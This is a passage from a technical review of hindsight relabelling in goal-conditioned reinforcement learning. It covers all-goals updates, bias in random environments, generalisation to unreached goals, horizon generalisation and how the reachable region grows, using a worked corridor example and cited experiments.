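$$\frac{1}{50}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{50}\right) \approx 9\%$$

of the relabelled moves. Under "final" and "episode" the figure is 2%. Since successes spread backwards only one step per update, it helps to have many places from which they can start.

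Performance got worse with *k* above 8. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed this to the shrinking share of data with the original goal, which is 1/(*k* + 1), or 20% at *k* = 4, 11% at *k* = 8 and 6% at *k* = 16. These entries are useful even when they contain only −1 rewards, because they record failure and are the only ones that concern the goals people actually give the agent.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) makes this point about goal-conditioned supervised learning, a simpler relative of HER that drops the rewards and imitates the relabelled episodes. It treats every move as a good example of how to reach wherever the agent ended up, and ignores that the move didn't help the agent reach its original goal. In the corridor episode above, it would copy the mistakes in the first 17 moves as ways of reaching cell 3. Q-learning avoids this because it counts steps,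 so a detour gets a lower value than a direct route.

### Updating every goal at once

An agent can learn about every goal from each move, rather than only four substitutes. Kaelbling did this with a table in 1993, but Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) note in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* that later work mostly kept to problems small enough for a table. A network that takes the goal as an input needs a separate calculation for each goal, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals.

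Moving the goal from the network's input to its output avoids this problem. Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018), in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this to goals that are positions on a screen. Their network takes an image of a maze and outputs a value for every action and every position at once. On mazes not used in training, its best version picked the correct first step towards 99% of the reachable positions and clearly outperformed a network that takes the goal as an input.

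Matthews and colleagues extended the design to any finite list of goals, and call it LEO, for "Learning Everything all at Once". For the corridor, such a network would take the cell number as its input and output 40 values, one for each of the two actions and 20 goals. After each move, the training program checks which goals the new state satisfies and reduces the total error over all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g} \Big( r_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s', a') - Q_g(s,a) \Big)^2$$

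For goals that the agent has just reached, the middle term drops out. The commanded goal doesn't appear in the formula and matters only when the agent acts, because it determines which of the outputs the agent looks up.

This lets an episode contribute to learning about goals it never reached. Suppose the agent has already learned the way to cell 6 from a lucky run in the corridor, and a later episode ends with a mistake in cell 3. The "future" rule can't relabel that mistake with cell 6, because cell 6 doesn't occur in the episode. The all-goals update can, and with the step-penalty reward it gives the wrong move a value of about −5.7 for cell 6, compared with −1.98 for the correct move.

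Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a video game that generates a new world for every episode. They defined 512 goals, from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. Updating all 512 goals made training 34% slower than updating one. Relabelling every move 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO, too slow to include in the comparison.

Two standard learners that updated only the commanded goal, PPO and a Q-learning method called PQN, did poorly on the full game. Hindsight relabelling improved PQN's average success slightly, but LEO improved it much more. On a simpler version with 136 goals, however, LEO did worse than PQN with relabelling. As Matthews and colleagues enlarged the goal set, PPO's success fell steadily, whereas LEO's levelled off beyond about 150 goals. The case for updating every goal is therefore strongest when there are many goals and the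 agent rarely reaches the one it was given.

LEO also did worse than the other learners on many easy goals, probably because its network doesn't receive the goal as an input and has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. A network that receives the goal can use its whole calculation for that one goal.

### From an accident to a command

To get the benefits of both designs, Matthews and colleagues trained two networks side by side, a LEO network and an ordinary one with the goal as an input. In one version of this method, Dual LEO, the agent acts on a weighted average of their values:

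$$Q = 0.3\, Q_{\text{LEO}} + 0.7\, Q_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The reward here is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent that has never collected coal on command might pick some up while pursuing another goal. The LEO network learns from this at once, and its values for coal rise above zero. The ordinary network learns only from commanded goals, so its values for coal stay near zero for every action.

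When the training program later commands the agent to collect coal, the average therefore ranks the actions almost exactly as the LEO network does. That ranking is rough, but sometimes good enough for the agent to succeed. The ordinary network can learn from each success. As its values grow, they dominate the average, so the ranking comes to follow this more accurate network instead.

Matthews and colleagues checked this by letting each network act alone at different points in training. The LEO network learned to collect coal early but never did it well. The ordinary network learned later and ended up much better, although PQN trained by itself never learned to collect coal. The pattern held for other goals too. Early in training on the simpler game, only the LEO network could reach the nine hardest of the goals the agent reached.

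Dual LEO did well on both hard and easy goals, and a version that used PPO as the second learner had the highest average success in both games. After a billion steps in the full game, the PQN version collected coal in 57% of attempts and made a stone pickaxe in 87%, but it never made an iron pickaxe, and its success rate on hundreds of other goals was practically zero.

The network needs outputs for every goal, so the list of goals must be short. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, Matthews and colleagues divided the floor into a grid and treated each grid point as a goal. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller maze and roughly matched the best of them in the larger one. With continuous actions, however, the policy needs a separate update for each goal, which reduced training speed by about 70%. A grid also becomes impractical when goals have many dimensions.

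### Goals that never occur

A substitute goal has to be an outcome the agent has reached. If the gripper never touches the box, every state in the episode achieves the same goal, the box's starting position, so the relabelled reward is 0 for every action, which is as uninformative as −1 for every action. Relabelling starts to help with pushing only once the arm has moved the box by accident, which presumably happens often when the box starts within a few centimetres of the gripper.

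Lifting the box by accident is much less likely. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues could train a pick-and-place policy only by starting half of the training episodes from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that the agent could learn without this help if some targets were on the table and the rest in the air. They also tried substituting goals close to those the agent had achieved, but this worked no better than the "future" rule.

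### Working out what an attempt achieved

Relabelling also requires a way to tell which goal a state achieves. One general method is to use the whole state as the goal. This requires no knowledge of the task, but the agent must then match particular joint angles and velocities of the arm even when only the position of a cube matters.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, start from the observation that a state proves the agent can reach every set of states that contains it. A recorded state with the cube at some position therefore counts as a success for "cube here, arm anywhere" as well as for an exact copy of the state. They describe such a set with a list *q* of ones and zeros that marks which of the state's variables matter. An attempt succeeds if the average squared error over the marked variables is small enough:

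$$\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i} \sum_i q_i\,(s'_i - g_i)^2 \le \epsilon_q$$

During training, the network takes a randomly varied *q* as an input, so a user can later choose what counts as success without retraining.

The method was tested with five learning algorithms on fixed sets of recorded robot data. On the manipulation tasks, average success rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0%. It reached 60.6% with goals that contained only the variables in the official success test, but someone has to specify those variables before training. The method made almost no difference in mazes where the state is just a position, because there were no irrelevant variables to ignore. In a maze with a four-legged robot, it sometimes reduced success, from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another. Random lists of variables are a reasonable default when nobody knows which variables matter,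 but they carry a risk when full-state goals already work.

When goals are written as sentences, no formula converts a state into the goal it achieves. Xu and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to describe what the robot did in a video of the failed attempt. If the robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead, the attempt counts as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". Such a model will usually produce some description even if the arm only twitched, so the researchers included an option to answer that nothing useful happened, and they separately checked whether each attempt matched its description.

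In simulation, a policy that at first never closed a microwave reached 60% success after 60 training steps with relabelling, but stayed at zero without it. On a physical arm, 160 attempts raised success from 0% to 56% with relabelling and to 22% without it.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by treating a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem as the right answer to a modified problem. This is sound only if the model's steps solve that modified problem.

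### When luck decides the outcome

Relabelling can go wrong when the same action in the same state can have different results, unlike in the examples so far. Suppose the agent must choose between a shortcut and a detour. The shortcut reaches the goal in one move half the time, and otherwise drops the agent into a pit, where the episode ends. The detour takes 20 moves and always reaches the goal. With the 1-or-0 reward and γ = 0.98, the shortcut is worth 0.5 and the detour 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.68, so the agent should take the detour.

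Now relabel with the "future" rule and *k* = 4. Each attempt at the shortcut enters the buffer once with the commanded goal and four times with whatever it achieved. Out of 100 attempts, the 50 successes produce 250 entries for the goal, all with a reward of 1. The 50 failures produce only 50 entries for the goal, with a reward of 0, and another 200 entries about how to reach the pit. The estimated value of the shortcut is therefore

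$$\frac{250}{250 + 50} \approx 0.83.$$

The detour involves no luck, so its estimate stays at 0.68. The agent learns to take the shortcut and ends up in the pit half the time.

If the true success rate is *p*, the same count gives an estimate of (*k* + 1)*p*/(1 + *kp*), which approaches 1 as *k* grows. Attempts at the shortcut under other commanded goals raise the estimate further, because they add successes for this goal but no failures. Schramm, Granados and colleagues call this survivorship bias in *USHER* (2022) and describe the result as a tendency to "run red lights".

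In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) took an arbitrary finite environment and added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They proved that if hindsight replay settles on stable values, it always overestimates that action's value, because wherever the agent lands, the action looks like a good way to get there. They also proved that this bias disappears in deterministic environments where the agent can get from any starting state to any goal, as it can in the corridor.

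Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by weighting the data. In the fork example, the chance that relabelling picks the goal is 1/2 before the outcome of the shortcut is known and 1 after a success. Successes are therefore twice as common among the relabelled entries as they should be, so each should count half. Failures are never relabelled with the goal, and weighting can't make up for these missing entries, so the method also draws some goals at random, independently of what happened in the episode. In a realistic task the probabilities are unknown, so a network has to learn them.

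In one test of the corrected method, a simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind that could blow the ball off course. The corrected method succeeded 75% of the time, against 55% for ordinary hindsight replay. In another test, a wheeled robot had to choose between a short route that was sometimes blocked and a longer one. In simulation, it succeeded almost always with the correction and about half the time without it. The physical robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with the correction and 4 of 10 without it, but that is too few trials to draw much of a conclusion. On three Fetch tasks without randomness, the two methods did equally well, as expected from the theory.

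The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Blier and Ollivier's own unbiased method doesn't relabel goals, but its estimates are noisier, and it did worse than the weighted method in experiments by Schramm and colleagues. Schramm and colleagues also argue that the proof behind an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, is faulty because it assumes that the outcome of a move is independent of the substitute goal, although the program picks that goal from what happened after the move.

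Tasks with random outcomes remain a standard test. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes a maze in which "black holes" transport the agent to a randomly chosen exit, and one of the exits is a dead end. In this maze, the seven methods compared in *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached between 26% and 53% of their goals with a four-legged robot. Overrating lucky outcomes may not be the only cause of the failures, since walking is hard for such a robot and the maze is large. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has five versions of the maze with the same walls and zero to four black holes, which offer a way to separate these causes.

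## From goals already reached to nearby goals never reached

Relabelling teaches an agent about goals it has reached. To go beyond them, the agent has to apply what it has learned to goals it hasn't reached, which a neural network makes possible. This works better when neighbouring goals require similar behaviour.

### The argument in five steps

1. Training on relabelled episodes makes the critic accurate for goals the agent has achieved.
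2. The critic's output changes smoothly with the goal, so its estimate for an unseen goal next to an achieved one is close to correct.
3. The actor learns from the critic, so a command to go to the unseen goal takes the agent somewhere near it.
4. In some episodes, the noise in the agent's actions covers the remaining distance.
5. The hit becomes new training data, the critic becomes accurate for the new goal too, and the process can repeat from there.

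For example, suppose a robot arm can reliably bring its gripper to any point up to 20 cm from its start, and an attempt succeeds if the gripper stops within 5 cm of the goal. A user now commands a point 26 cm away. If the network sends it only to the 20 cm mark, the gripper stops 6 cm from the goal and the attempt fails. The attempt succeeds if the network's response to the new goal, or noise, moves the gripper just 1 cm closer.

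*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* similarly assumes that a policy trained on enough goals in some area should be able to reach the other goals in that area and should occasionally reach goals just outside it. Occasional success is enough for the fourth step, because even one success gives the critic something to learn from.

Pitis and colleagues add a small random number to every action and replace 10% of actions with random ones. The share of random actions rises by 10 percentage points each time the agent reaches its commanded goal during an episode. The agent therefore travels fairly directly to a goal it knows and then wanders around it, where it is most likely to find new goals.

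In the second step, the network's output usually changes gradually with its input, but its estimate for a new goal is accurate only if the true value also changes gradually.

### A lower bound for new tasks

Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, turn this condition into a formal assumption. They assume that the value of a policy is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change as the task changes:

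$$|V^{\pi}(s,g) - V^{\pi}(s',g')| \le L \cdot d\big((s,g),(s',g')\big)$$

A task here is a starting state *s* together with a goal *g*, and *V*^π(*s*, *g*) is the expected return of policy π on that task. The constant *L* is the limit on the rate of change. The function *d* measures how different two tasks are:

$$d\big((s,g),(s',g')\big) = c\,\|\varphi(s)-\varphi(s')\| + \|g-g'\|$$

The first term is the distance between the starting positions, for example of a box on a table, weighted by *c*. The second term is the straight-line distance between the two goals. Ren and colleagues use *c* = 3, so moving the box's starting position by 1 cm counts as much as moving the goal by 3 cm.

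From this assumption they derive a bound for whole collections of tasks:

$$V^{\pi}(T') \ge V^{\pi}(T) - L \cdot D(T,T')$$

*T* is a distribution of old tasks, *T′* is a distribution of new ones, and *V*^π(*T*) is the policy's average value over the old tasks. *D* is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. To calculate it, pair each old task with a new one, average the distances within the pairs, and choose the pairing that makes this average smallest. If the old goals are 10 and 20 cm from the start and the new ones are 13 and 23 cm away in the same direction, the best pairing matches 10 with 13 and 20 with 23, so *D* is 3 cm. (The other pairing gives an average of 10 cm.)

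The proof pairs each new task with an old one. In each pair, the value of the new task is at least the value of the old task minus *L* times the distance between the two tasks. Averaging this inequality over all pairs gives a bound for any pairing, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound.

Suppose that the policy's average value on the old tasks is −10, which corresponds to arriving on about the 12th move when γ = 0.98, and that *L* is 5 per centimetre. If the new goals are 3 cm away on average, the policy's average value on them is at least −10 − 15 = −25, which corresponds to arriving on about the 35th move. At 8 cm the bound is −50, the value of never arriving, so it guarantees nothing.

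That value of *L* is realistic for the robot experiments of Ren and colleagues, at least for a goal region 50 cm across. They tune *L* rather than measure it, choosing it so that the value could fall by 5/(1 − γ) across the width of the goal region. With γ = 0.98 that is 250, five times the range of possible values. So even if the policy is perfect on the old goals, the bound is informative only for goals within a fifth of the region's width of an old one. The method worked reasonably well as long as *L* wasn't too small, but we can't infer from this how smooth the values were.

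The bound also concerns *V*^π, the return that the policy actually earns, rather than the critic's estimate or the value of the best possible policy. Either of those can change smoothly from one goal to the next while the policy's actual return collapses, as happens in the coded corridor.

### Carrying over what works, in two corridors

Suppose the agent has mastered cells 1 to 5. From cell 0, the critic's values for these goals are 0, −1, −1.98, −2.94 and −3.88. Continuing this series smoothly gives about −4.8 for cell 6, which is the value of six correct moves in either corridor. The critic's estimate can therefore be correct for a goal the agent has never reached, but whether the agent reaches it depends on what it does in cell 5.

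In the plain corridor, the agent will probably go right in cell 5 too and reach cell 6 on its first attempt. An agent that has learned to reach only cell 3 may already go right everywhere, in which case it will also reach cell 20 on its first attempt. For such a policy, each extra cell lowers the value by at most 1, so *L* is 1 per cell. The trip to cell 3 has a value of −1.98 and cell 20 is 17 cells further, so by the bound, the trip to cell 20 has a value of at least −18.98. The actual value is −15.9.

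This jump isn't certain, because it depends on how the cells are represented. If the network receives the cell number as a single number, cell 5 looks much like cell 4. If it has a separate input for each cell, the weights attached to cell 5 have had no training, and only the parts of the network that all cells share can carry anything over. Schaul and colleagues give the similarity of features as one reason why their network could generalise between goals. (The other was that the training goals were spread over the whole space.)

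In the coded corridor, the same network gets the agent only as far as cell 5. When commanded to go to cell 6, the agent makes the five moves it has learned and then has to guess the next one. If the guess is wrong and the policy has no noise, the agent fails every time, and the policy's value drops from −3.88 for cell 5 to −50 for cell 6. The Lipschitz condition then requires an *L* of at least 46 per cell and gives a lower bound of −50 for cell 6, which holds for any policy. The best policy's values are just as smooth as in the plain corridor, but the agent hasn't learned that policy.

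Getting to the edge is still a large gain. Suppose the agent knows the correct moves in cells 0 to 14 and is told to go to cell 16. If its guess for cell 15 is right, it will usually arrive. If the guess is wrong, only a random action can move it the right way from there. When 10% of its actions are random, half of those are correct, so it makes the right move on 5% of its visits to cell 15. Allowing for random mistakes on the way, it reaches cell 16 in about 1 episode in 36 as long as the network keeps its wrong guess, compared with 1 in 21,845 if it chose every move by coin toss.

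Noise is much less likely to get the agent across a larger gap. If the network's guesses are wrong in both cell 15 and cell 16, the agent reaches cell 17 in only about 1 episode in 750. Each further wrong guess makes success roughly 20 times rarer. In a task like the coded corridor, generalisation and noise can therefore extend the agent's reach by a cell or two at a time, but not from cell 3 to cell 20 all at once.

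With a lookup table, learning to reach cell 5 doesn't change the entries for cell 6, so a command to go to cell 6 doesn't even take the agent to the edge of its reachable region. The agent can still explore, but not by generalising from one goal to another.

A table of values can support some generalisation. Schaul and colleagues arranged the values in a grid with one row per state and one column per goal, left some entries blank, and approximated the grid with a short list of numbers for each row and each column. They filled in each missing entry by multiplying the lists for its state and goal. The resulting policies got worse only gradually as more entries were missing. This method can fill in values for reaching a known goal from a new state, but it needs at least some entries in the goal's column, and that column is empty if the agent has never reached the goal from any state.

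### Close in space but many steps apart

Walls cause a different problem because they can give nearby goals very different values. Suppose two goals are 10 cm apart, on opposite sides of a thin wall, and the agent can reach the nearer one in 2 moves but needs 40 to go round the wall to the other. With γ = 0.98, their values under the best policy are −1 and about −27. In open space, where the agent covers 5 cm per move, shifting a goal by 10 cm changes its value by at most 2. The wall therefore raises the necessary *L* from 0.2 to 2.6 per centimetre.

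If one *L* has to cover every pair of tasks, this single wall makes the bound 13 times looser everywhere. Ren and colleagues avoid this by requiring smoothness only within a region, such as one side of the wall, but then the bound doesn't cover the step from one side to the other.

A smooth critic can mislead the agent in the same way as a distance reward. If the critic has learned that the near goal is 2 moves away, it will tend to estimate that the far goal is about 4 moves away, so the agent heads for the wall. The agent gets close to the far goal, as the third step predicts, but random movement can't get it through the wall.

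Ren and colleagues met this problem when they put a fixed wall between the box and the goals in a box-pushing task. Their method uses the bound to choose practice goals, so it depends on the distance *d*. When they replaced the straight-line distance with the distance along a route around the end of the wall, the agent needed significantly less experience to learn the task. However, they had to draw this route by hand, and they leave learning a good distance to future work.

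Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that whether the critic learns such a distance by itself can depend on network depth. They use contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic without rewards. One network turns the current state and action into a vector, and another turns the goal into a vector. Training pulls the two vectors together if the agent reached the goal later in the same episode, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different episode. The closer the two vectors are, the higher the critic scores the action for that goal.

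In one maze, a simulated four-legged robot had to start by walking away from its goal to get round a wall. A critic with 4 layers gave high values to positions near the start, as if it were measuring the straight-line distance to the goal through the wall. A 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze and were highest around the goal. This is a picture of a single maze, but it suggests that generalisation doesn't have to cause this mistake. Both critics' outputs are smooth, but the critics differ in which positions they treat as close together.

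### Tests on goals left out of training

Schaul and colleagues separated generalisation from exploration by giving a network the true values for some goals and testing it on others. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal.

In one test, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals in a room of 7 by 7 squares, some covered in deadly lava. Its policies for the other half reached what they call a useful level of quality. Because the split was random, nearly every missing goal had neighbours that the network had seen, so this tested interpolation. In a related experiment with three rooms, they continued training on the missing goals. The network performed well after about 1,000 samples, while one trained from scratch needed 100,000. This supports the last step of the argument because it means the agent can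 learn a new goal quickly once it has some data about it.

In a harder test, the network trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room grid and then had to reach goals in the fourth. It scored 24%, give or take 8 percentage points, which is clearly better than random and would probably produce some hits if the agent were exploring. But the training data included starting points in the fourth room, though never goals there, and the network used the same features for states and goals. Unlike this network, an agent at the frontier has no data from the area beyond it and no true values supplied by an experimenter.

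When the network learned from rewards with a form of Q-learning, training was less stable. The network generalised well only if it could train on about a quarter of all combinations of state and goal, and even then it didn't reach 100%.

Pitis and colleagues report a test closer to the situation of an exploring agent. They combined hindsight relabelling with maximum entropy-based prioritization, which replays stored episodes more often if they contain unusual outcomes. This doesn't change which goals the agent is given to pursue, so any progress towards a goal beyond the achieved set has to come from the network generalising from the rarer goals in its data.

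In one task, a robot arm had to lift a box at least 20 cm. Relabelling alone failed, but the agent had some success with the reweighted data. In the other task, a point had to travel from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner, and the reweighting didn't help. Pitis and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger gap in the maze between the goals the agent had reached and the goals it was supposed to reach.

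The two tasks also differ in other ways. An agent that has lifted a box by 5 cm can lift it by 20 cm by continuing the same movement, much as in the plain corridor. In a maze, the right direction changes at every turn, and walls separate points that are close together. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of the gap's length from that of the maze's layout.

Another of their experiments comes closer, because it changes only the height of the target. As they raised it, an agent with ordinary relabelling could no longer solve the lifting task in a reasonable time. So relabelling and generalisation can reach only so far without help, even when the required movement stays much the same. This fits the earlier finding that agents could learn to pick up a box if some targets were on the table, because the agent could already reach those.

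Even goals the agent has already reached cause trouble if it rarely visits them. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ViSA* that contrastive critics are accurate only for goals the agent visits often. One reason is that training samples most goals from the near future. With γ = 0.99, it samples a state 200 steps ahead only about one seventh as often as the next state. States late in an episode, which often require several steps in the right order, therefore rarely serve as goals.

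Their method takes each goal that the training procedure has picked and adds a second state from later in the same episode, usually close to its end. The extra state serves as additional information for shaping the critic's vectors. They compared several versions on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to turn a valve by half a turn at constant speed:

| Source or use of the extra state | Result compared with the earlier contrastive method |
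|---|---|
| later in the episode, mostly near the end | best |
| later in the episode, mostly soon after the first goal | better |
| any time in the same episode | slightly better than before, but behind the versions above |
| anywhere in the replay buffer | worse |
| near the end of the episode, but without the new training objective | worse |

Raising γ to 0.999 or 0.9999, which gives distant rewards more weight, didn't help either. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that this blurs the difference between states a few steps away and states many steps away. On a physical hand that had to turn a valve to a given angle, their method succeeded about 60% of the time, roughly 1.5 times as often as the earlier method. The simulated results come from only three runs per version, so the exact ranking of the versions may not be reliable.

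The robot has visited all the extra states, so the results concern the first step of the argument, which assumes that the critic is accurate throughout the achieved set. This assumption is least likely to hold near the frontier, where the agent has few hits to learn from, and any extrapolation beyond the frontier starts from those poor estimates.

Some recent robot policies are designed to extrapolate. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) learns from demonstrations how observations, goals and actions are related, and uses these relations to act on goals that the demonstrations don't cover. It substantially improved success on such goals in five simulated and two physical tasks. It also indicates which unseen conditions are better suited to extrapolation, which an ordinary critic doesn't. So far, it requires goals in a compact form, such as a few numbers, and can't take images or sentences. *Act2Goal*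 (2025) depends less on reaching a new goal at the first attempt. The robot tries unfamiliar tasks, relabels what it achieved, and adjusts part of its network, which closely resembles the last three steps of the argument.

### From short trips to long ones

A goal can be new to an agent in two senses. The agent may never have reached it, or may have reached it only from nearby and now has to reach it from far away. In the second case, the agent already has experience of every part of the route, and the difficulty is combining them.

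Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study this second case. A policy has horizon generalisation if acting optimally on all trips shorter than some distance *c* implies that it acts optimally on all longer trips too. They show that this follows if the policy chooses its actions by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

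The distance from *s* to *g* can't be larger than the distance via a waypoint *w*, but it can differ from the distance from *g* to *s*, so it is a quasimetric. In the corridor, getting from cell 3 to cell 10 takes 7 moves, but getting back takes only 4, because one wrong move returns the agent to cell 0 and three more take it to cell 3.

Such a policy can take the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the shortest route to it. Myers and colleagues call this planning invariance, because the agent gains nothing from a planner breaking the trip into stages. The proof then repeatedly doubles the distance the agent has mastered. Suppose the agent has mastered all trips of up to 5 cells. A goal 10 cells away has a waypoint 5 cells away. The agent already acts optimally towards that waypoint, and the same action is optimal for the goal, so it has also mastered trips of 10 cells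 and, by the same reasoning, trips of 20. Without planning invariance, this is not guaranteed. Myers and colleagues construct policies that are optimal up to some horizon and fail one step beyond it.

The proof assumes that the agent has mastered short trips from every starting point. In the coded corridor, one-move trips from each of the cells 0 to 19 would teach the agent the whole code, and it could then join them to reach cell 20. But the agent always starts in cell 0, so it can't practise the move from cell 15 until it can reach cell 15. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude generalisation to states the agent has never seen. Their theorem helps an agent make full use of the area it has explored, but gives no guarantee beyond it.

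In practice, the success rate falls as goals get farther away. Myers and colleagues measure this loss with η, the fraction of the success rate that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive critics that used the ordinary distance between two vectors and about 0.8 for a critic designed to obey the triangle inequality. If η stays constant, three doublings leave 12.5% of the original success rate for the ordinary-distance critics and 51% for the triangle-inequality critic.

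They also add up the success rates over all distances, to get a measure they call reach. In units of the distance that the agent has mastered, the worst case is

$$1 + \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta} \quad \text{for } \eta < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, and at η = 0.4 it is 3. From η = 0.5 upwards it is infinite, because each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the one before and loses at most half of the success. Even with infinite reach, the agent isn't reliable at every distance. With η = 0.8, a perfect success rate falls to 80% after the first doubling, which is already below a 90% standard for the reachable region. But 80% is far more than the agent needs to collect new hits.

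They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on starts and goals at most 10 metres apart and tested it on longer trips. Some of the success carried over, though no method generalised perfectly, and how much carried over depended on both the learning algorithm and the design of the critic. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, the critic that obeyed the triangle inequality again tended to keep more of its success than a standard one.

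The comparison also included a random policy. This policy is perfectly invariant to planning because it ignores its goal, but it generalised poorly because it had never learned to reach nearby goals. Consistency between near and distant goals therefore helps only if the agent is good at reaching the near ones.

### Deeper networks

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in a U-shaped maze, but varied the depth of the networks. Their four-legged robot trained only on pairs of starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then had to reach goals on the far side of a wall, up to 6 units away. With 4-layer networks, it reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 layers it sometimes reached even the hardest goal.

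Networks in reinforcement learning usually have only 2 to 5 layers. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, where training wasn't restricted to short trips, Wang and colleagues found that going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied performance by 2 to 5 in robotic manipulation and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a certain depth, which was 8 layers in one large maze and 64 in a humanoid maze. Making the networks wider also helped, but in all three environments where they compared the two, doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers helped more than any increase in width they tried.

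These gains seem to depend on the contrastive training method. Actor-critic methods that learn from their own estimates, including two that used hindsight relabelling, stopped improving at 4 layers and sometimes did worse with deeper networks. Contrastive learning from a fixed set of recorded data also gained little from depth. Adding 60 layers to the standard combination of hindsight relabelling and an actor-critic learner is therefore unlikely to bring the same benefit.

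A deeper network could do better because it generalises better from the same data, or because its policy collects better data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues had one network, the collector, gather all the experience, while two learners, one deep and one shallow, trained only on its replay buffer. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. When the collector was shallow and explored less of the environment, both learners did about equally badly.

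## How the reachable region grows during training

A network can generalise only from the experience it has, and that experience depends on how far the current policy gets. Training is therefore a loop in which each relabelled success helps a later attempt get slightly farther, and that attempt is then relabelled as a success too.

### Forty episodes instead of a million

Suppose an agent in the coded corridor reliably reaches cell *k* and its goal is cell 20. It makes the *k* moves it knows and then guesses the next one. The guess is right half the time. When it is right, the agent enters cell *k* + 1, and relabelling stores the episode as a success for that cell. Otherwise, the agent tries again in the next episode. Each new cell takes two episodes on average, so 20 cells take about 40 episodes, while blind search takes about a million.

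The loop is faster because it keeps every correct guess, whereas blind search has to make all of them in the same episode. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of getting each guess right, the expected numbers of episodes are

$$\text{blind search: } \frac{1}{p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n} \qquad\qquad \text{loop: } \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p_n}.$$

A lucky agent can add several cells in one episode, which lowers the average from 40 episodes to 21. If the agent also remembers and avoids its wrong guesses, the average falls to 11.

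These figures assume that a single success is enough to learn each move, but learning a move reliably usually takes far more episodes than finding it. If the network needs 100 successes per cell, and its chance of guessing right stays at one half until then, the corridor takes 4,000 episodes, which is still far below a million. The loop would lose its advantage only if each cell needed more than about 26,000 successes.

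The agent also makes wrong moves on the way to the edge. If 10% of its actions are random, it makes each known move correctly 95% of the time and gets as far as cell 19 in 38% of episodes. If one success per cell is enough, the total rises from 40 episodes to 68. If the network also repeats a wrong guess until a random action happens to be correct, the total is about 360.

If the commands come at random from cells 1 to 20, many episodes send the agent to cells it can already reach, and the total is about 144 episodes even without slips. The agent must also respond to a distant command by going to the edge of its reachable region, which requires a network that generalises between goals.

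Pitis and colleagues simulated a similar loop without the learning. The goals are the numbers 0 to 100, and the agent starts with only 50 in its achieved set. When told to go to a number it has already reached, it lands there 40% of the time, one step away in either direction 40% of the time, and two steps away in either direction 20% of the time. Each command to go to an edge of the set therefore moves that edge outward by 0.4 on average, so an agent that always goes to an edge reaches both ends after about 250 commands. Choosing goals at random from past outcomes is slower because most of those outcomes are not at an edge.

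### A curriculum that nobody wrote

A curriculum is usually a sequence of training tasks that a designer has ordered from easy to hard. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe relabelling as an implicit curriculum, because the substitute goals shift from ones that even a random agent achieves to harder ones. In their experiments, the commanded goals come from the same distribution throughout training.

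Suppose the program picks substitute goals at random from each episode in the coded corridor. When the agent tosses a coin in every cell, only 2.5% of these goals are cell 5 or beyond. When the agent knows the first ten moves and is told to go to cell 20, at least 55% are. The rule for picking substitutes is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from the change in the episodes.

Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that relabelling, unlike an explicit curriculum, needs no control over the states in which episodes start. But in their first pick-and-place runs they did control the starting states, beginning half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper.

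### Does the order cause the learning?

The outward shift alone is weak evidence that the order helps. It would appear in any successful run in the corridor, whatever caused the success, because an agent can't visit cell 10 without passing through cell 9.

One could test the effect of order by saving the buffer from a complete training run and training a new learner on it in shuffled order. For a lookup table in the corridor, Q-learning would eventually arrive at the same values, as long as training keeps replaying every move. But the experience itself had to be collected in easy-to-hard order, because no agent can try a move in cell 15 before it gets there. A network might also learn better in that order, because a policy that works for one goal is a good starting point for the next.

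Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated their three robot tasks with the same goal in every episode and found that the agent learned more slowly than with varied goals. They therefore recommend training on several goals even when only one matters.

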